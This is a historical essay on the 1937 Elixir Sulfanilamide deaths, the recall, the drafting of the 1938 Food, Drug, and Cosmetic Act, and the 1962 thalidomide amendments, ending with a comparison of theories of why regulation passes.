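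The first people poisoned by Elixir Sulfanilamide died more than two weeks before anyone raised the alarm. US Deadly Events' *Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning due to addition of diethylene glycol* lists the victims by state, largely from the research of Barbara Martin, who wrote a book on the disaster. The earliest victim on the list, a 22-year-old in Clayton, Alabama, died on 24 September. By 11 October, when doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the AMA, about forty people in nine states had died.

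Ten of those forty had died in Mississippi, but they came from many different towns. In Tulsa, eight people had died within ten days, seven of them children and four in the same hospital. A cluster like that was much easier to recognise than scattered deaths. Thirty years earlier, scattered deaths had also hidden the dangers of headache powders.

The AMA requested samples from Tulsa and the formula from Massengill. On 18 October it announced that eight of ten patients given the elixir in Tulsa had died. Its chemists were considering three explanations: a mistake in manufacture, a chemical breakdown of the sulfanilamide, or a poisonous ingredient in the liquid.

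They tested four preparations on rats, rabbits and dogs to find out what had killed the patients. According to *The Elixir Sulfanilamide-Massengill* (1937), an editorial comment in the Canadian Medical Association's journal, the animals received pure diethylene glycol, pure sulfanilamide, Massengill's product, or a copy that the chemists had made from pure ingredients in about the same proportions. The copy let them check whether contamination or a bad batch was to blame. They concluded that diethylene glycol had killed the patients and that sulfanilamide had played no appreciable part. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) writes that Morris Fishbein stopped the presses of the AMA's journal so that the next issue could carry a full account.

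The episode supported the AMA's case for its private system of drug approval, because its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had never accepted the elixir. On 21 October, *"REMEDY" CAUSES 14 DEATHS* (1937), in New Zealand's Southland Times, quoted the association's view that the deaths should be "a final warning to physicians" against prescribing semi-secret preparations. But the episode also exposed the system's weakness, because many doctors were prescribing products without the Council's approval. According to AIHP, the vast majority of the victims had taken the elixir on a doctor's prescription. One of the prescribing doctors, A. S. Calhoun, had practised for more than 25 years when the elixir killed six of his patients, including his best friend.

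### The recall

The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a New York physician. One of its inspectors confirmed that eight children and one adult had died, and other inspectors went to the company's headquarters and branch offices. They found that Massengill already knew and had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors. The company had asked for the product back but had not mentioned that it could kill. At the FDA's insistence, it sent a second message, which included the words "Product may be dangerous to life".

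Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, along with state and local health officials, while newspapers and radio stations broadcast warnings. The inspectors used the company's shipping records to trace the elixir to wholesalers, then to drugstores and finally to patients. At one business they went through 20,000 sales slips. They also had to find the company's 200 salesmen, who had handed out samples to doctors. A salesman in Texas told them where his samples had gone only after state authorities jailed him.

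The last step, from drugstore to patient, was the hardest. Some druggists had sold the elixir without a prescription to people whose names they did not know, and some doctors had kept poor records. One prescription in East St. Louis identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". A woman in the same city told an inspector that she had destroyed her bottle, but when he asked how, she said she had thrown it out of a window. He found it unbroken in the alley with enough left to kill a child.

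A South Carolina doctor falsely told an inspector that he had given the elixir to five people and that none had died. Local people told the inspector about a lumber mill worker who had died after taking it. The man's sister said that her family had followed custom and put his medicines on his grave, where the inspector found a bottle with the doctor's prescription label. Four of the doctor's patients had died. Other doctors worked hard to help, including one who postponed his wedding to search for a three-year-old whose family had moved into the mountains.

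The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint. Patients had therefore drunk less than six gallons, and about eighteen people died for each gallon drunk. At that rate the recovered stock would have killed more than 4,000 people, although doctors would probably have recognised the cause long before patients had drunk it all.

### Why the case depended on the word "elixir"

The FDA made 25 seizures under the 1906 act, all for misbranding. The act did not ban a medicine for being poisonous, and Massengill had made the elixir as it intended. The label did not mention diethylene glycol, which was not among the ingredients the act required labels to disclose.

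To a pharmacist, however, an elixir was a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. The name was therefore a false statement about its contents, which the act still prohibited after the Supreme Court's cancer cure ruling of 1911. Ballentine writes that if the company had called its product a "solution", the FDA could not have brought any charge. The FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, complained that he had to proceed on a "technical and trivial" charge.

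Prosecutors later charged the firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, with adulteration as well as misbranding, according to the official case notice, the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*. The court threw out some of the counts. Massengill pleaded guilty and was fined 16,800 dollars, then pleaded guilty in a second case and was fined another 9,300. Together the fines came to about 250 dollars for each death. Victims' relatives had collected more than 150,000 dollars in damages by October 1938, according to TIME.

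In October 1937 Massengill said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." He argued that the firm had met a legitimate demand from doctors and could not have foreseen the deaths. The second claim was weak, because medical journals had already published evidence of the danger. By December he was telling customers that the sulfanilamide might be to blame, although TIME reported that pathologists working for the FDA had already traced the deaths to the diethylene glycol. Watkins killed himself after learning what the elixir had done.

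### How many people died

Published death counts range from 71 to 107 or more. The Canadian journal gave 71 deaths by 6 November 1937, TIME gave 73 in December, and Cavers gave "at least 73, perhaps over 90" in 1939. Wax (1995) counts 105 in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, and The Scientist gives the same total, made up of 71 adults and 34 children.

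The totals rose because investigators needed time to trace the deaths and decide which of the doubtful ones the elixir had caused. The latest date on the US Deadly Events list is 31 October 1937, so everyone on it had died before the first of these counts appeared. Some popular accounts give a figure of 107, which is also the lower end of the total of 107 to 115 printed on the US Deadly Events page. That total is an addition error, since the state figures above it add up to 98 to 106. The best figure is therefore about 105, with a few uncertain cases.

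### What the pending bills lacked

Copeland's bill had passed the Senate seven months before the poisoning and was waiting in the House. Had it been law, Massengill could still have sold the elixir. Every version since 1933 had made it an offence to sell a drug that was dangerous when used as directed, which would have given the FDA proper grounds to seize the elixir. But no version required makers to test a drug or notify the government before selling it. Cavers conceded that the disaster might well have happened under any of them.

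Copeland responded with a separate bill, S. 3073, during the special session of Congress at the end of 1937. It would have banned interstate sale of any drug that was "not generally recognized as safe" unless the packer held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding the drug "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed it without debate on 5 May 1938. In the House, Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a similar but more complete bill, H.R. 9341. Lea's committee added Chapman's text, with minor changes, to Copeland's main bill, and the combined bill became law.

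The table shows how each law or bill would have treated the elixir.

| Law or bill | What Massengill had to do before selling | What officials could do after the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 act | Nothing | Seize it because its name was false |
| Copeland's main bills, 1933 to 1937 | Nothing | Seize it as dangerous when used as directed |
| S. 3073 | Obtain a finding that it was not unsafe | Act against its sale without that finding |
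| 1938 act | File evidence of safety and wait | Seize and destroy it if Massengill had not filed, or suspend the application if he had |

### The new drug section

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defined a new drug as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the use its labelling recommended. A drug also counted as new if tests had convinced the experts it was safe but people had not yet used it widely or for long. Congress exempted medicines that had been subject to the 1906 act if their labelling still recommended the same use.

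A maker who wanted to ship a new drug between states had to file an application with the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA. The application had to include:

- full reports of the tests of whether the drug was safe;
- a list of its components and a full statement of its composition;
- a description of the factory and its methods;
- the proposed labelling, and any samples the Secretary asked for.

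If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, and the maker could start selling the drug. The Secretary could postpone that date by written notice, but to no later than 180 days after filing. To keep the drug off the market altogether, he had to notify the maker, offer a hearing and issue a refusal before the application took effect.

The act therefore gave officials the power to object to a drug before a deadline, although later accounts often describe it as a power to approve drugs. Copeland's S. 3073 would instead have kept a drug off the market until the Secretary made a finding. If the FDA had too few staff to keep up, S. 3073 would have delayed safe drugs, while the act would have let unexamined ones onto the market.

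Officials who examined an application in time could block a drug without proving that it was harmful. The act required the Secretary to refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, the results did not show that the drug was safe, the factory's methods could not guarantee its quality, or he had too little information to decide. The elixir would have failed at once, since Massengill had no safety tests to report and would have had to list diethylene glycol among the ingredients. In the early 1960s the FDA used these provisions to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market.

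If the Secretary refused an application, the maker could appeal to a federal district court. The court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, and the drug stayed off the market during the appeal unless the court ordered otherwise. The Secretary could also suspend an application that had taken effect if later experience showed that the drug was unsafe. Selling a new drug without an effective application was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 dollars, or three years and 10,000 dollars for a repeat offence or an intent to defraud.

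The act also banned makers from stating on labels or in advertisements that a drug's application had taken effect. Congress did not want buyers to mistake a filing with the government for an endorsement, as the guarantee on Johnson's cancer treatment had encouraged them to do.

The section required makers to show only that a new drug was safe, not that it worked. Other parts of the act dealt with useless medicines after they went on sale. A drug was now misbranded if its label was false or misleading "in any particular", so prosecutors no longer had to prove that a seller like Banbar's had meant to deceive. Labels had to list active ingredients, give adequate directions and warn against dangerous uses. The definition of a drug now included products meant to affect the body's structure or functions, which covered weight-loss drugs such as dinitrophenol. The act also covered cosmetics.

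Most of the act took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it, but the new drug section and the bans on dangerous drugs and injurious cosmetics applied immediately.

### The apple growers and the courts

The deaths did not settle the bill's other disputes. In March 1938, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission authority over advertising, despite Copeland's objections. The last major dispute was over apples.

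Growers sprayed fruit with lead arsenate, which left some of the poison on the skin. The FDA limited how much could remain, but its limits were not legally binding. When a grower contested a case, the government had to persuade a jury that a tiny residue was dangerous, which was very difficult. Copeland's bill let the Secretary set binding limits, so the government would only have to prove that the fruit exceeded them, and a grower whose fruit did could win only by challenging the limit.

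The International Apple Association had worried about the Secretary of Agriculture's powers since the spring of 1933, when Tugwell lowered the limit for lead arsenate. Growers protested, and the Secretary, Henry Wallace, soon restored the limit to 0.02 grain per pound. The association wanted judges to decide the scientific facts for themselves instead of accepting the Secretary's findings whenever substantial evidence supported them. The change would also have applied to other regulations under the bill.

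The growers persuaded a majority of Lea's committee to meet some of their demands. Under the committee's version, anyone affected by a regulation could ask a federal district court within 90 days to block it, and in some circumstances the court could hear new evidence. There were more than 80 district courts, and a single ruling against a regulation could have stopped its enforcement across the country for months or years. A company could also wait to challenge the regulation until officials tried to enforce it.

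Wallace, who headed the department that included the FDA, wrote that if this provision stayed in the bill, "it would be better to continue the old law in effect". He was therefore prepared to lose the bill, including its new safety requirement, eight months after the poisonings. The Department of Justice criticised the provision, the AMA's journal attacked it, and Cavers reports that it drew more protests from consumers than Senator Bailey's limit on seizures did. The House passed the bill on 1 June 1938 with the provision intact.

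Negotiators from the two houses then compromised. Challenges would go to a federal appeals court instead of a district court, any new evidence would go back to the Secretary first, and his findings would stand if substantial evidence supported them. The negotiators also relaxed the limit on multiple seizures, so that the FDA could again make many at once if it had good reason to think a misbranded product was dangerous, fraudulently labelled or seriously misleading. Cavers thought these exceptions made the limit harmless.

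The Senate agreed on 10 June and the House on 13 June, five years and a day after Copeland introduced the first version of the bill. Copeland died four days after the House vote, of a condition that Cavers believed overwork had made acute. Roosevelt signed the act on 25 June.

### Did public outrage pass the act?

Most accounts say that the deaths led to the law. Wax writes that Congress passed it in response to the disaster. Junod writes that a drug crisis pushed the bill into law, but adds that it is hard to say how long the bill would otherwise have taken.

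*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, describes this explanation as part of a common story about regulation, in which a dramatic event rouses the public and the public forces politicians to act. Carpenter developed his own account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. According to a former FDA employee's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, Carpenter rejects the idea that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". He argues that the press gave the poisonings limited coverage, and that the FDA and its allies in Congress used them to argue for a law the agency already wanted. The agency also impressed Congress by carrying out the recall well.

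The bill's progress through the House supports part of Carpenter's argument. The House did not act on it during the special session that followed the deaths. Lea's committee reported it on 14 April 1938, six months after the first alarm but less than four weeks after Roosevelt signed the act that settled the advertising dispute. That dispute had killed the bill in 1936. If outrage had been the main force, the House would probably have moved sooner. Cavers also wrote that during the five years there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Without the poisonings, Congress would probably still have passed a food and drug act around that time, but it would not have had the new drug section, for which Cavers held the deaths directly responsible.

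The claim that coverage was limited is harder to judge. News agency reports of the deaths reached papers across the country within days, and papers in Berkeley, California, and Biloxi, Mississippi, put them on the front page. TIME quoted a federal agent as saying that Massengill's staff "just throw drugs together, and if they don't explode they are placed on sale". But the bill got much less attention than the deaths. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Few people seem to have followed what Congress did about the poisonings, which gave the FDA and the committees more influence over the details of the bill.

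Massengill also complained on 23 October that "two sources" were trying to "capitalize on this tragic occurrence", but he refused to name them. He may have meant the AMA and the FDA, which had both used the deaths to argue for their own systems of control.

### Had the FDA already asked for this power?

Carpenter's account is strongest if the FDA already wanted the power to check drugs before sale. According to Asterisk, he writes that it had been seeking that power for some time before 1937. Cavers's account of the drafting in 1933 appears to contradict this, because the FDA was then to go on acting only after drugs were on sale. *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the FDA's own short history, lists the main changes the agency sought in the 1930s. They concern food standards, false claims for drugs, cosmetics, medical devices, factory inspections and advertising, but not checks on drugs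 before sale.

Both accounts can be true if the FDA wanted something it did not ask Congress for. An early draft reportedly had a clause on registering new drugs, which suggests that the drafters, mostly department officials, had considered a check before sale. But registration might have required much less than safety tests, and none of Copeland's main bills before the deaths included the idea.

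Campbell's public statement after the poisonings was also ambiguous. He asked for a law requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed. The pending bill already met that request by banning dangerous drugs, and he did not say whether he also wanted officials to check drugs before sale. Copeland then went further with S. 3073. According to Cavers, Copeland kept in constant touch with the FDA and consulted it on amendments, so its officials probably helped to shape the new drug section. There is little evidence that they had pressed Congress before October 1937 for the power to check drugs before sale.

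### Who died, and whose death people noticed

The Asterisk review says that the victims were mostly African-American men, whom the press largely ignored, and that sympathy grew only after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture highlighted the death of a young white girl. Ballentine instead emphasises the many children who had taken the elixir for sore throats.

The US Deadly Events list gives the age and sex of most victims but not their race. It has 105 separate entries: 51 men, 13 women, 36 children under 18 and five people without details. Even if every man listed had been Black, Black men would have been just under half of the dead. They may still have been the largest single group, especially in Mississippi, where 14 of the 23 people listed were men. Children were about a third of the victims overall but most of those in Tulsa, whose deaths the public heard about first.

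The men may also have drawn less sympathy because the elixir was used to treat gonorrhoea. One man who died in Jacksonville, Florida, was taking it for that disease, and another who died there five days later may have been. Newspapers could more easily present a child with a sore throat as an innocent victim. Victims of the Jamaica ginger poisoning of 1930 had similarly suffered from their reputation as drinkers.

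The girl in the report was probably Joan Nidiffer, a six-year-old from Tulsa. Her mother, Maisie, wrote to Roosevelt that Joan had died in pain and asked him to prevent "such sales of drugs that will take little lives". MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* adds that Maisie enclosed a photograph of Joan, which many newspapers printed.

Joan's death gave reformers a victim to point to, but her story cannot have been what first drew Congress's attention. The Department of Agriculture wrote its report in response to resolutions from both houses. Congress therefore received its official account of the disaster from the department that wanted the law.

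## Which explanation fits: catastrophe, press, profession, industry or agency

The argument over who was behind the 1938 act is part of a wider debate about why governments regulate markets. Scholars have attributed regulation to disasters, market failures, self-interested firms, journalists, professions and ambitious agencies. Each explanation fits some of the medicine laws well and others badly. The 1962 drug amendments are another test of these explanations, because they followed a disaster that happened mostly abroad.

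### Disasters with and without laws

FDA's *Part III*, a short official history, attributes both the 1938 act and the 1962 amendments to therapeutic disasters. Critics of the laws often give the same explanation. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a 2026 paper, argues that the two laws made drug development inefficient and calls them "crisis-driven regulatory panic".

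The new drug section of the 1938 act is the best evidence for the catastrophe explanation, because Congress added it only after the elixir deaths. But medicines have often injured people without Congress passing a law in response.

Jamaica ginger paralysed thousands in 1930 but did not lead to a drug law. In 1941 patients took tablets of sulfathiazole, another sulfa drug, that were contaminated with the sedative phenobarbital. US Deadly Events' *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning* reports more than 82 deaths, nearly as many as Elixir Sulfanilamide caused, yet Congress passed no comparable act.

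Congress has also legislated without a disaster. The FDA history traces laws of 1954, 1958 and 1960 on pesticide residues, food additives and colorings to hearings held by Representative James Delaney. These laws made manufacturers show that the chemicals were safe, much as the 1938 act had for drugs.

Political scientists have tried to explain why only some disasters lead to policy change. John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, described policymaking as three separate streams: the problems competing for attention, the solutions people have ready, and the politics of the moment, such as the public mood and the balance of parties. Policy can change when the three meet, and a disaster can draw attention to a problem at the right time.

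Thomas Birkland later narrowed Kingdon's term "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition of a potential focusing event, which is sudden and fairly rare, causes or threatens harm concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The deaths in St. Louis and Tulsa fit this definition well, but the scattered headache powder deaths do not.

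Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect they will have. According to DeLeo and colleagues, many disasters draw a burst of attention but no action, and a single event seldom changes policy by itself. School shootings, for example, rarely lead to new laws because rival groups fill the debate with competing accounts of the problem. But the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. As with the oil spill, a bill was already waiting when Elixir Sulfanilamide killed its victims, though the deaths also added something new to the bill.

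Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after a disaster, organised groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. A disaster's effect therefore depends partly on who is ready to use it, so the other explanations matter too.

### Buyers who needed protection

On the public interest account, governments regulate because a market is failing its buyers, who in this case could not judge what they were buying. Firms solved part of the problem without government. Law and Libecap describe how food companies such as Heinz and the National Biscuit Company, and grocery chains such as A&P, built brands that stood for quality. That worked for qualities customers could notice, such as whether a biscuit was stale. It did not work for medicines, since Peruna was one of the best-known brands in the country.

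The 1902 law is the best evidence for the public interest account. Vaccines became much cleaner, which buyers could not have achieved by shopping more carefully. The 1906 act also did some good. After Wiley left, the Bureau of Chemistry certified the quality of some products and gave manufacturers technical advice, and many foods improved.

Buyers' ignorance gave people a good reason to want a law, but it does not explain when Congress passed one or what the law contained. Buyers were as ignorant in 1880 as in 1905, and Congress had bills in front of it for nearly all of the 27 years before the 1906 act. Law and Libecap conclude that the bureau never successfully regulated patent medicines, whose dangers had roused much of the support for the law. They also found that enforcement tended to succeed only when manufacturers gained from the bureau's expertise.

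### Firms that wanted rules

Capture theory holds that firms give politicians votes and campaign money in return for rules that keep out newcomers or raise their rivals' costs. A rule can be worth a great deal to a few firms while costing each buyer only a few cents, so only the firms organise. Law and Libecap trace the argument to the historian Gabriel Kolko, writing in 1963, and the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, writing in the 1970s.

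Even a rule that treats every firm alike can have this effect. If a licence requires a laboratory that costs 10,000 dollars a year, a company that sells a million doses a year pays one cent a dose, while one that sells 50,000 pays 20 cents. The large company can then welcome a strict rule, as Parke-Davis did in 1902, because the rule is much harder on its small competitors.

Several historians have found evidence of business support for the 1906 act. Wood (1985), in *The Strategic Use of Public Policy*, disputes the belief that the act was purely a consumer measure. Many food and drug manufacturers worked to get it passed, hoping to gain an advantage over domestic competitors and to sell more in other states and abroad. Barkan (1985), in *Industry invites regulation*, argues that most industries planned for regulation because they expected it to help their products in weak markets. High and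 Coppin (1988), in *Wiley and the Whiskey Industry*, used Wiley's letters from 1904 to 1906 to document the straight whiskey makers' support for his bill. Their later book, *The Politics of Purity*, describes Wiley as secretly allied with firms that expected to gain.

The evidence for what firms wanted is stronger than the evidence for what they got. According to Law and Libecap, Wiley tried to enforce the act in ways that helped producers of straight whiskey and foods without preservatives. But his successors were mostly professional civil servants without close ties to those producers, and the act did little to keep competitors out of the market. The bureau's technical advice benefited different firms from those that had expected to gain from the law.

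Capture theory also explains the food provisions of 1906 better than the medicine provisions, which the Proprietary Association fought. In the 1930s the Association and other trades weakened a bill they had not asked for. Only in 1902 is there a good case that the leading firms wanted a medicine law and got much of what they wanted from it.

### Journalists and doctors

Law and Libecap give a less flattering account of reform, in which journalists wanted readers, officials wanted larger budgets, and each helped the other by frightening the public. This fits the known dealings between Wiley and Adams. The two men could have invented a problem, since the public could not easily check their claims, but much of the evidence against the medicines came from other people. The scare over food preservatives was based on much weaker evidence.

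The press explanation is most convincing for the winter of 1905–06, when no mass poisoning had occurred and the magazines were the most obvious new influence on the Senate. It explains little about the other early laws, because the 1902 act passed almost unnoticed and the press largely ignored the bill of the 1930s.

The American Medical Association's support was just as uneven. It lobbied hard in 1906, but its support was lukewarm in the 1930s, when it depended more on drug advertising. This change is hard to reconcile with any account that treats the profession as a steady force for regulation, and it fits the view that doctors' organisations were most active when their interests matched those of patients.

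Individual doctors contributed more consistently by recognising what was causing the harm, as in St. Louis and Tulsa. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* gives a similar role to Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, from whose work Senator Estes Kefauver learned what thalidomide had done abroad. Without these doctors, the injuries might have remained unexplained for longer, though the doctors did not write the laws.

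### Agencies that wanted power

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets and responsibilities. In Daniel Carpenter's subtler explanation, an agency's power depends on its reputation with audiences including Congress, the public, scientists and the firms it regulates, and the agency protects that reputation carefully. Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* reports that Carpenter spent twelve years on the research and used more than a hundred archival collections.

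*Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick 2011), a political scientist's review of Carpenter's book, accepts Carpenter's argument that FDA officials used the deaths of 1937 to win powers they already wanted, and finds the same account convincing for 1962.

An agency's plan explains why a shock led to one remedy and not another. Law and Libecap suggest that the Bureau of Chemistry was perhaps the only group to gain lastingly from the 1906 act, although it remained small until the late 1930s. But agency plans don't explain the timing, because the agencies' ambitions were much the same in the years when no law passed. Wiley was calling for a general law by the mid-1890s and waited about a decade for it. The FDA had a bill before Congress for more than four years before the elixir reached the market.

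The safety requirement of 1938 is also harder for Carpenter's account to explain than Melnick allows, because there is little evidence that the FDA had asked Congress for it before the deaths. It is uncertain whether federal officials had any part in the 1902 bill.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The West German firm Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative thalidomide in 1957 and sold it without prescription, partly for morning sickness. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that by the time sales stopped in 1961, the drug had damaged the limbs, eyes, ears or internal organs of some 5,000 West German children, many of whom died young. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with malformations.

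Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States, and Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the FDA, reviewed the application. Kelsey had noticed reports of side effects in Germany and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The 1938 act made the company responsible for replying, and thalidomide never went on sale in the United States.

Some Americans took thalidomide even though it was unapproved. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs that companies neglect, explains that a maker could distribute an unapproved drug freely to qualified investigators if the label said it was for investigational use. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, thousands of Americans were taking thalidomide in the summer of 1962, eight months after it was withdrawn in Germany and Britain,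 and most people had never heard of the danger. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* counts twelve American victims.

Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, had been investigating the drug industry since about 1960, mainly because of its high profits. His bill would have shortened patents, lowered prices, restricted marketing and made companies prove that their drugs worked. It did not have enough support in the Senate.

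On 15 July 1962 *The Washington Post* ran Morton Mintz's story about Kelsey on its front page, under a headline calling her a "heroine" who had kept a bad drug off the market. According to the Asterisk review, Mintz got the story from Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee and then confirmed it with the FDA. Carpenter describes the story as "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

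In his short recollection for Nieman Reports, Mintz describes the story's effect on public opinion but does not mention where the story came from. Reporters often leave out their sources, so this neither confirms nor contradicts Carpenter. The leaked story was true, and the subcommittee contributed by choosing when it came out and by giving the press an American heroine instead of a distant tragedy.

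President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, he went within a few weeks from opposing Kefauver's bill to calling it too weak. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October, less than four months after the article.

The amendments required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and told the FDA to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938. They gave the agency stricter control over drug trials, whose participants now had to consent, and moved the regulation of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA. They also set rules for good manufacturing and gave inspectors better access to company records. They left out most of Kefauver's provisions on price competition.

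Cato's main objection is that the effectiveness rule had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 act already let officials keep unsafe drugs off the market. The 2026 paper on path dependency adds that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. The objection is persuasive about the effectiveness rule but not about the whole law, because Americans had received thalidomide through loosely supervised trials, and the new controls on trials dealt with that directly.

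The effectiveness rule makes more sense as something the FDA already wanted. Melnick reports Carpenter's finding that, before the 1962 amendments, officials were already saying they could not judge a drug's safety without considering its intended use, and therefore whether it worked. The amendments gave a firm legal basis to a practice that had already begun.

Whether the rule helped patients is a separate dispute. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the FDA approved 61 per cent fewer new chemical drugs after 1962 than he would have expected without the amendments. That figure depends on his assumption about how many drugs companies would otherwise have developed. A rule against useless drugs should also reduce approvals to some extent. But Cato cites research that the lost drugs were not only the bad ones, and if so, the amendments delayed or prevented some good treatments.

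Foreign experience suggests that the amount of harm does not determine how quickly a government acts. West Germany had about 5,000 injured children, no effective drug law and a government friendly to its large pharmaceutical industry. In Britain, the government and the industry agreed that no drug would go on the market until a Committee on Safety of Drugs had considered it. This arrangement was voluntary, and statutory controls replaced it only in September 1971, under a 1968 act, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, *Drugs safety*). The United States, with far fewer victims than West Germany, had a binding law within months because a senator, his staff and an agency were already working on one.

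Carpenter's account fits 1962 better than 1938. The FDA gained authority over nearly every stage of a drug's development, while Kefauver got little of what he wanted on prices. But the initiative came at least as much from a Senate subcommittee as from the FDA. Congress also needed a frightened public before it would act, since the bill had sponsors before July 1962 but was making no progress.

### Six conditions

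No single explanation covers all four laws. The cases suggest six conditions that may have to be in place before a shock leads to a binding law:

- Visible harm: people can see the harm, trace it to a product and identify with the victims.
- A named gap: an agency can say what the existing law fails to cover.
- A drafted bill: somebody has already written the remedy.
- Outside supporters: organised groups beyond the industry want the law.
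- A divided industry: some firms would prefer one federal rule.
- An independent channel: the public can hear about the problem from a source that the industry's money does not control.

The table compares the four laws with four harms that led to no new drug law at the time. A dash means the question did not arise or the evidence is too thin to judge.

| Case | Visible harm | Named gap | Drafted bill | Outside supporters | Divided industry | Independent channel |
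|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 act | Yes | Disputed | No | One medical society | Yes | Yes, for the deaths |
| 1906 act | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Food makers only | Yes |
| 1938 act | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the safety rule | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the deaths |
| 1962 amendments | Mostly abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes |
| Headache powder deaths, 1903–05 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
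| Jamaica ginger, 1930 | Partly | No gap | No | – | – | – |
| Radium tonic, eyelash dye and diet drug, early 1930s | Partly | Yes | From 1933 | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Sulfathiazole, 1941 | Yes | No gap | No | – | – | Yes |

A bill did not strictly have to be drafted before a disaster for regulation to follow. In the 1902 case, the St. Louis deaths came before the bill, which passed in under three months because it was short and few firms objected. The safety rule of 1938 was also new, but Congress could attach it to a bill that was nearly finished. In each case Congress could adopt the remedy quickly, whether or not it had been drafted beforehand.

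Every law had supporters outside the industry, but such support also went years without producing a law. In 1935 women's organisations and the FDA had a bill and a collection of injuries to cite, and the Senate still voted to protect patent medicines from multiple seizures. In 1902 the only known supporter outside the industry was the local medical society, which may have been acting for officials and manufacturers. Organised support probably helps, but it has never been enough alone.

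Jamaica ginger and sulfathiazole harmed many people but revealed no obvious gap in the law. Contaminated medicine was already illegal, so officials could pursue the makers without a new law. The law did not stop the sale of headache powders, the radium tonic or the eyelash dye, but their victims were scattered or few, and the industries resisted a general bill.

Congress can respond to a scandal by fixing a different problem from the one that caused the harm. Outrage over filthy meat helped pass a law on medicine labels in 1906, and birth defects caused by a sedative later helped pass a rule on drug effectiveness. Both times, a broad bill was already pending, and its sponsors could present the scandal as a reason to pass all of it.

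The condition about industry needs the largest change. Divisions among vaccine makers helped in 1902, because the strongest firms wanted inspection. But there is little sign that any large drug company wanted the 1962 amendments, and the patent medicine makers never wanted the 1906 act. In all four cases, the firms that might have stopped the law had either given up trying or lost the power to do so. Publicity made it risky for senators to shield the medicine makers in 1906. By 1938 Congress had settled the dispute over advertising. Removing most of the price provisions in 1962 probably gave the drug companies less reason to fight.

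This version could become true by definition, since any bill that passes has overcome its opponents. It is useful only if people judge it before the vote, from what firms tell committees, what they fund and which clauses they oppose.

An independent channel for reporting harm mattered most in 1905, when advertising contracts kept newspapers quiet about it. In 1902 and 1938 ordinary newspapers reported the deaths but gave the bills little coverage, and Congress passed them anyway. The public therefore needed to hear about the harm for a law to pass, but it seldom heard much about the bills.

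With these changes, the six conditions become:

- Visible harm, or a near miss, that people can trace to a product and that has victims they identify with.
- A gap in the existing law that officials or legislators can name, even if it did not cause the harm.
- A bill that can move quickly, because it is already before the legislature or is short and narrow.
- Organised supporters outside the industry, who help but cannot pass a law alone.
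- Firms that have lost either the wish or the power to block the bill.
- A channel, free of the industry's money, that carries news of the harm.

Disasters and exposés best explain when Congress acted. Officials and legislators usually chose which gap in the law to fill, and industry had the most influence over how strict the final law was. Journalists and doctors mattered chiefly by making the harm visible, though both also lobbied in 1906.

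### The limits of eight cases

Six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table has only eight rows. Several conditions also appear together, so no comparison can separate their effects. For example, the 1906 and 1962 laws both had an agency, a drafted bill, outside supporters and a willing publication, and the table doesn't show whether either law would have passed without one of these.

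The choice of cases is a more serious weakness, because it began with laws that passed. The conditions those laws shared may also have been present in many cases where no law followed. The four harms without a law are meant to correct this, but they are not a fair sample of failures. Most are well known because reformers used them, while harms that nobody found useful left fewer traces. Adams listed the headache powder deaths to support his campaign, and the FDA put the radium tonic and the eyelash dye in its exhibition.

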